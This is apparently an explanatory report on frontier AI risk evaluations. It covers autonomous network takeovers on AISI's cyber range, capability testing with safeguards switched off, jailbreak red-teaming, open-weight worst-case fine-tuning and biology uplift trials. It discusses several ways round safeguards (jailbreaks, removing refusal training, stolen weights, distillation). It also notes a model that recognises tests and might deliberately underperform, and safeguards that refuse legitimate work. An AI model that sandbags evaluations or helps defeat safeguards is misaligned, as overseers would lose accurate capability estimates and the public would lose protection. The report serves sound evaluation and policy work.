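The test also supports the claim that these models can find their own way through a hardened network from the inside. Experts had looked for weaknesses in the design and tried to remove them, but the models still found a route without credentials, hints or human help.

According to AISI's technical report, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because those ranges contained planted weaknesses, so models had less need to do original research.

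The network had no planted route, but it did have an accidental weakness, the router error, which had got past careful design and expert review. Administrators of real networks also misconfigure routers, so exploiting the error did not by itself make the attack unrealistic. The error does make it harder to know how the models would have done against the network AISI meant to build.

Zero Energy can fairly be called well secured by ordinary standards. It had many good protections, but Credential Guard was off and the latest patches were missing. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, but this does not show that the models can beat any well-secured system. Irregular reported that the same model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible because the organizations used different targets and did not measure hardness on a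 common scale.

### Breaking into a defended company from outside

AISI did not test whether the models could do this. Because of the router error, the models did not need to break in from outside, and once inside they had no security team to get past.

The length of an attack might matter a lot if there were defenders. On the ranges where AI defenders faced Claude Opus 4.6, most of those that noticed the attack did so within about two hours. A security team that was equally quick would have most of a 15-hour attack left to respond. The models may also have been easy to notice, since experimenting on live services tends to cause errors and strange traffic.

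Irregular's results suggest that stealth has not improved as quickly as the ability to take over networks. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol never did, yet they averaged 52% and 51% on Irregular's short evasion tasks. The comparison does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, and short tasks may not capture how a model would behave over a long attack. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model much better at taking over networks is also better at hiding.

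Zero Energy ended once a model obtained the administrator's hash, so it did not test whether the models could keep their access or cause harm with it. An attacker with the hash would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out, or do some other damage, before someone noticed. Many intruders would find this easy with so much access.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI used the phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" to mean that the models might show more ability with better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might notice when a model was wasting time or supply a missing piece of information.

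The phrase describes what the models can do. Neither 12 out of 12 nor even the 78% lower bound is a minimum success rate against real companies. An alert security team could make the rate much lower even if the models were just as skilled.

Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, so an attacker has fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

The network also had no users, who can help or hinder an attacker. A real employee might open a malicious attachment or leave a password in a shared document, but might also phone the IT department about a computer behaving strangely. Similarly, the route the models found might not exist at a company whose logins go through a cloud service, but that company could have other weaknesses, like the ones AISI's models found in its own cloud platform.

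### How different groups read the result

AISI's main conclusion, that the models could compromise "a more secure network without human help", stays close to what it tested. It also saw a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upward this year and sees no evidence that progress is slowing. AISI's surprise is informative because it builds these tests professionally and had good reason to make this one last.

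AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold by carrying out a novel, end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy attack fits most of that description, but it skipped the first stage, so it was not fully end-to-end.

OpenAI's response was mostly about access. The company told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that OpenAI had then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity work. This does not contradict AISI's finding, because OpenAI was describing its efforts to control who can use an ability that the model has.

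The NCSC drew the broadest practical conclusion in a response by Peter Haigh, which addressed all organizations, including the many whose networks are very different from Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organizations to reassess their risk. It advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

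The test does not directly support either piece of advice, because the models did not have to break in through an internet-facing system and AISI did not compare patched and unpatched versions of the network. The advice is still sensible. If a model can take over a well-secured network once it is inside, keeping it out matters more. Epoch AI provides stronger evidence for fast patching. It found that a freely available model could use Firefox's published fixes to build attacks before users received the update. The NCSC also has to advise organizations before anyone has run a perfect test, and these precautions would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be smaller than Zero Energy suggests.

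Much of the press led with the fastest run. Shanklin (2026) put it in the headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Constantin's headline also used it, but the article gave the median of 15.4 hours and explained that the safeguards were off. A reader who saw only the headlines would think the attack usually took five hours, about a third of the median.

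Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) went further, with a headline that means "ChatGPT broke British defenses in 5 hours. Experts spent months building them." The summary explains that this was a test range, but the headline could easily give the impression that an ordinary chatbot had broken into real British systems. Thesis9 also points out that setting five months against five hours compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. The build time doesn't show how long another attacker would take. The useful comparison would be with human experts attacking the same network.

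*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) is a more accurate headline. The models solved the range the first time AISI used it. That limits how well Zero Energy can measure progress, because future models can be faster or cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra but can't improve on its success rate.

### Separating the break-in from the takeover

In the next version of the range, AISI plans to run separate tests with the model starting outside the network and with it already having a foothold inside.

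This would show where an attack is most likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets in from outside in 3 runs out of 10 and takes over the network in 9 out of 10 runs that start with a foothold. Its chance of completing the whole attack would be roughly:

0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The current Zero Energy result is an estimate of something like the 0.9, the chance of success once the model is inside the network. Someone who mistook it for the chance that a complete attack succeeds would overestimate the danger more than threefold. A tester who reported only the 27% would understate the danger by hiding how little the network's defenses did to stop the model once it was inside. That would matter most to a company whose employees often fall for malicious emails, because its attackers could often start from inside the network.

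## Testing a model with its own safeguards disabled

AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, so it measured a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public cannot use. AI companies often do the same when they rate their own models. They then have to decide whether the safeguards on the public version are strong enough for a model with those abilities, which takes a different kind of test.

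### What testers remove and what they leave

A filter is a separate program that reads a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about hacking or biology, and a slower model to decide whether to block the response. Other detectors monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. Switching all of these off doesn't remove the model's training to refuse, which is why GPT-5.4 still declined 36 ExploitGym tasks without its filters.

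Companies also give approved users a more permissive version of the product. OpenAI does this for security professionals through its Daybreak program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers of the program, Blue and Red. With standard safeguards, the Astra model completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams write to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The model had the same skills in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what OpenAI allowed it to do.

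Daybreak Blue still has limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also keeps monitoring Daybreak Blue users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

The most thorough approach is to use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI used one for its hardest biology tests of Astra. On a test of predicting how mutations would affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On another, about which animals' cells certain bat viruses could enter, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. Refusals evidently did not lower the ordinary version's scores much on these tests. Because a helpful-only version can also do slightly worse than the ordinary one, it is safer to test both and report the higher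 score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

| Method | What testers remove | What usually stays |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off filters | Automatic blocking of requests and answers | The model's training to refuse |
| Approved access | Some limits on work that could help attackers or defenders | Identity checks, monitoring and blocks on the most dangerous requests |
| Helpful-only version | Training to refuse, and often the filters too | The developer's control over who can run it |

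The abstract of AISI's Zero Energy paper says only that "cyber safeguards" were disabled, which could describe any of these methods. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so any remaining refusals can't have lowered their scores much. Refusals could have affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, if the method left its refusal training in place.

When a model does refuse during a capability test, the testers have to decide how to score it. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, the equivalent of 38 correct answers. OpenAI then counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, which raised the score to 90%, or 54 answers. That means Astra avoided about 16 questions and got six wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. On this test, that method would give:

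38 ÷ (60 − 16) ≈ 86%

The experts scored 80%, so Astra looks worse than the experts if refusals count as failures and better under either of the other methods. Counting refusals as correct gives the highest score the model could have achieved, which is useful for a company that wants to avoid missing a danger. But it can also make a newer model look more capable because it refuses more often. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI said this was the main reason for some very large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores.

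### Rating the capability before the safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of complete attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Neither definition includes the model's filters or its willingness to help, so OpenAI rates what the model could do and considers its safeguards afterwards.

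OpenAI writes separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and judges the remaining risk: how likely severe harm would be in actual use, with the safeguards on. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

It is much less clear how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, endorses the kinds of safeguards that version lists but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also describes the Critical threshold for hacking as sounding extremely high, though about 16 months later OpenAI had a model that might meet it.

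Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising these rules, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also assesses capability before safeguards. Under its second version, from 2024, testers had to assume that people might bypass a model's safeguards or steal the model, and therefore test it without refusal training that could hide dangerous abilities. If the model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, that realistic attackers would be very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. This standard is more specific than OpenAI's, although "realistic" and "very unlikely"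 still require a lot of judgment.

The third version, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports. In these, Anthropic judges the overall risk by considering a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards together. Outside experts review some of the reports.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also considers capability before safeguards. It defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took steps to reduce that risk. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under the September 2025 version, an internal governance body has to accept that argument before general release.

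The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies define levels of risk largely in terms of capability, and evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. But a company takes its safeguards into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. The safeguards must also be robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

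In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the code and a similar California law. The company still uses its own framework where its practices go further than the law requires.

These rules all come from companies or depend heavily on them. A company tests its own model, decides whether the model has reached a threshold, and usually judges its own safeguards. Outside tests like AISI's are therefore a useful check on the capability rating, even though they don't evaluate the safeguards.

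### Why not just test the product?

A company could save itself trouble by testing only the version of a model it sells. The results would be more relevant to most customers, and nobody would confuse an unrestricted laboratory model with the one they use.

People can get past safeguards. While testing Astra, OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it should refuse. It found some that got the model to help with exploits, and added further protections. A test of the finished product would have shown only that the prompts used in that test no longer worked. Someone might later find a new jailbreak and gain access to whatever the model could do.

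Safeguards also change after release. A company may loosen its filters because they annoy customers, or offer a more permissive version to new groups of users, as OpenAI plans to do through Daybreak. Safeguards can also get worse by accident, and the jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 Astra declined in some respects. A company that had tested only the protected product would have to repeat its capability tests after each change to find out how much harm was now possible.

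Theft of a model's weights is less likely but potentially worse, because the thief could run the model without OpenAI's filters, account checks or monitoring, and could train away its refusals. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra partly for this reason. OpenAI's staff also use models before the public safeguards are finished, so those safeguards wouldn't help if the model itself did something harmful at that stage.

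Testing a model with its safeguards on can also lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a very capable model gets a low score because its filters stop it from doing anything dangerous. If the company treated that score as the model's capability, it might conclude that the model was harmless and did not need the filters. Measuring capability with the filters off, before deciding which safeguards the model needs, avoids this.

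A model tested without its safeguards differs from the released product, and the difference matters when estimating what an ordinary user can do today. OpenAI's default filters stopped every one of GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym, so the model's score without them greatly overstates how much help a person could get by openly asking for an exploit. A company that publishes an alarming capability score should also test its safeguards.

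### From Astra's rating to its release

OpenAI's Astra models are one example. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, as High. Its stated reason was that the model could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next model, a conclusion it had reached the previous night. The company introduced stricter rules for using Astra internally, including monitoring that could alert a person to stop a task, and paused any work that didn't comply.

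By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Besides the browser attack described earlier, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours. These results are impressive, but OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and its experts described attacks on only two. Irregular tested other targets and saw no success against fully hardened ones. The rating is a reasonable judgment based on several kinds of evidence rather than a score compared with a cutoff.

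OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. The Critical rating affected the conditions of the release but did not stop it. As it had explained beforehand, OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a group of testers, with a wider group of defenders to follow through Daybreak Blue. It made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered risky, and could suspend people who repeatedly tried to build attacks. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it was exceeding its instructions. This monitoring runs while the model works, so the model can do some damage before the system intervenes.

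OpenAI then tested the safeguards. In one set of tests, it used prompts written to defeat earlier models and turned the filters off, so that only the model's own refusals could stop them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the hacking prompts, and Astra refused 91.5%. The improvement would probably be smaller against prompts written to defeat Astra. However, half of the prompts in the test came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize one attacker's methods.

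Automated attackers also searched for weaknesses in the complete system. Part of that work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a single A100-class chip, or nearly 23 years. The attackers could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, which real users cannot. This access makes the test harsher than ordinary misuse, which is sensible because real attackers have more time and are far more numerous.

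OpenAI also hired four outside companies to look for jailbreaks. It counted a jailbreak as serious only if the model agreed to help and remained good at hacking, which OpenAI checked by running the model on ExploitBench. Some jailbreaks confuse a model so much that its answers become useless, so this is a good way to combine a capability test with a safeguard test. The four companies found no jailbreaks that met the criteria, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist.

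Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate use. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. The share of dangerous requests that got through fell by about half, while the share of harmless requests refused rose almost fivefold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the hacking safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

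OpenAI's advisory group and leaders judged the safeguards good enough for a public launch. The full report behind that decision is confidential because it could help attackers, so outsiders can see the main tests but cannot check the judgment.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

The next public version was a harder case in some ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main ratings:

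| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released publicly with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The cheaper Sol model was now also rated Critical for hacking, about four months after GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen short of that level.

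OpenAI found that both models had become easier to jailbreak in some tests, so it changed which high-risk requests the models would refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly solved the problem. The company also strengthened its protections against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another one. Distillation matters here because the copy would not have OpenAI's filters or account checks.

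OpenAI had therefore decided to release a more capable model that was less resistant to misuse in some respects, after adding protections to compensate. The decision may well have been justified, but it shows why capability and safeguards need separate ratings. A single overall score could have stayed the same while both the danger and the effort needed to contain it increased.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worried that a model might deliberately do badly on the biology tests. Switching off safeguards would not prevent this, because the model could hide its ability without refusing anything.

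AISI published its Zero Energy results two weeks after the card came out. The results supported the Critical rating but couldn't confirm that the public version was safe to release, because AISI had not tested the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

Some security teams can use a model with even fewer restrictions. On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find flaws and confirm that attackers could exploit them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%.

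The comparison with Astra is rough because the conditions may have differed, but it suggests that extra training in hacking can add some ability beyond what testers see when they remove a general model's safeguards. The objection that these tests use an unrealistic version of the model is weaker for approved customers, because they use a less restricted model.

### Models that anyone can download

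If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without filters or account checks and train away its refusals. A test without safeguards is then close to a test of the product. It may even underestimate what attackers could do with the model, because they can add new skills as well as remove restrictions.

In August 2025, before releasing the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology they let it browse the web, and for hacking they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges. The trained model still did worse than o3, a model available only through OpenAI's own services, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. Compared with other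 downloadable models, it was at most slightly better in biology and did not substantially advance what was already available.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Both models in the comparison are now far behind those of late 2026, but the method is still useful because it tests what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into, instead of assuming that users will leave it unmodified. However, it could only estimate the worst case using the training methods available in 2025. Someone may invent a better training method after the weights are public, so a developer planning to publish them needs a larger margin for error.

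In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried a different kind of protection with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data so that users would have less dangerous knowledge to unlock. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

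The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept almost nine-tenths of its original score:

81 ÷ 90.5 ≈ 0.90

The model also kept most of its improvement over its predecessor. Its score rose by 48 points with the removal and would have risen by 57.5 without it. One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful for ordinary work.

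Removing training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user has no refusal behavior to undo. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, twelve days after the release. A person who downloads them has to supply the missing knowledge, perhaps by training the model on public material about hacking. That takes some effort and expertise, so the 81% is a fair estimate of what a casual user would get. The 90.5% is probably a better estimate for a determined attacker, since it shows what the model could do when it had that knowledge. Researchers could measure how much protection the removal gives with a test like OpenAI's in 2025, which would try to train the missing skills back in.

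## Biology uplift studies and the barriers they leave out

A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself because everything happens on computers. To make a biological weapon, a person has to get materials and equipment and then do weeks of laboratory work that can easily fail. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biology is therefore unlikely to have one clear line at which a model becomes dangerous. A model could instead help people by different amounts at many stages.

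Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Uplift studies usually give the comparison group internet access, because otherwise the measured uplift would include the benefit of information that anyone could find with a search engine.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.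 The virus they worked with was harmless.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a comparison group, which could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety filters. Neither group could ask another person for help. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

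Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had to find out what to do, choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

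The secondary outcomes were a little better for the models. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. That difference was significant, although excluding dropouts can make the two groups less comparable. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference.

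Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What "no significant difference" rules out

The trial rules out the large effect many people expected. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the comparison group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group's four successes out of 77 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the models of mid-2025 did not bring novices like these close to the predicted levels in eight weeks.

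But a smaller effect could still have mattered, and the trial was poor at detecting one because only nine people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. The confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

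The result is also more than a year old. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days. Not everyone used the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

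A common explanation for the novices' failures is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from experience and struggle to learn from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report another. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Newer models gave correct advice more often. This fits Hong and colleagues' observation that people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

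If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the same trial with 2026 models could turn out quite differently. But better advice wouldn't guarantee more successes, because novices would still have to carry it out correctly.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that safety assessments put too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One success is little evidence of how many others have tried and failed, and a case from chemistry may not apply to virology. But the laboratory trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which specialists had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor.

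### Question tests and written plans

Models look much more impressive in tests that involve no laboratory work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Newer models have gone further. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 0.22.

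A model's own score does not show what a novice could do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where that comparison was possible. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so people failed to get the models' full performance even on tasks that involved no laboratory work.

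Written-plan studies are closer to a real project because participants have to fit many stages together. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. In an early trial with novices, the group with Claude did somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

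Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included a trial of this type among its biology tests. Anthropic concluded from the tests as a whole that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, and released it with stricter protections. It described this step as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Using such a trial as a reason for precaution is sensible. A good written plan does not show that someone could carry it out, but a company that waited for proof might release a dangerous model in the meantime.

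Later trials tested people with more training. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic compared PhD biologists who could use a model with others who had only the internet. Those with a model scored 0.64 and the others scored 0.37, but none of their plans was fully workable.

The table compares the advantage that AI gave in these tests.

| Test | What people had to do | Advantage from AI |
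|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (Mythos 5.1) | Nothing, because the model worked alone | 2.6 times the experts' score |
| Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Answer questions with AI's help | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Written plans (Mythos Preview) | Write a plan with AI's help | 1.7 times the score |
| A typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | Do the work by hand | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (estimated) |
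| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Succeed at every stage by hand | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (not significant) |

Among the tests that involved people, the advantage from AI was smaller in those that included more of the real work. The missing obstacles probably explain part of this, but the tests also differed in their models, participants and scoring. The laboratory trial used older models than some of the others, so the gap between its results and theirs may now be smaller.

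Some newer tests try to make their questions more realistic. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents which experiment to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. An experienced biologist could supply that hint, but a novice probably couldn't, so the same model may be much more useful to the biologist. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar test in November 2026, with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI used raw data because the tidy images in scientific papers can leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

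*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger human study of a pre-release model, with 527 teams of non-experts working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. More than 2,000 people registered, and the researchers checked each person's background by hand. A study of this size can detect effects that a trial with 153 people would miss, but it still can't measure the effect of an obstacle it leaves out.

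### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The novices in Cambridge had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and the researchers paid them by the hour. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention, and risk infection and arrest. Companies that make DNA to order may also screen the attacker's orders. The participants did not have to combine their work into one complete project, and Hong and colleagues made some tasks easier than they would be in reality.

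Leaving out an obstacle has a different effect here than it did in the Firefox test, because the obstacle is missing for both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people succeed in the laboratory without AI and 10% with it. Outside the trial, only one in ten could get the materials. The chance of doing both would be:

Without AI: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

With AI: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01

The real chances are much lower than the trial would suggest, but AI still doubles them. Now suppose that AI also helps people get the materials, so that two in ten manage it:

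0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02

AI would then make success four times as likely, and a trial that handed out the materials would have missed half of that effect. A study without these obstacles will therefore overstate how many people could succeed, but it may understate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic has tried to measure one of these obstacles on a computer by testing whether a model can design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening and still work. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to stop reporting this test because it doubts that a high score means the DNA would work in reality.

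The trial also left out the safeguards on commercial models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Participants in an uplift study don't risk losing their accounts that way. But safeguards can also be missing in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for the eleven months up to April 2026.

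The trial was harder than real life in some ways. Participants could work only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined group could take a year and might include someone with laboratory training. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory, even though they would need less help than a novice to become dangerous.

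The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a rough link between laboratory results and actual risk. Forecasters thought that if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it suggests that they did not expect lack of laboratory skill to be the only barrier.

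### How Anthropic judges its newest models

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon.

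Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The judgment about Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the evidence about Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that its strongest models have. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The Cambridge trial does not justify dropping this assumption, because it tested much older models and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

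The CB-2 decision depends more on expert opinion. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. None thought it matched a world-leading expert. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision, pointed out that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations of this kind. With so few experts, replacing one or two could noticeably change the result.

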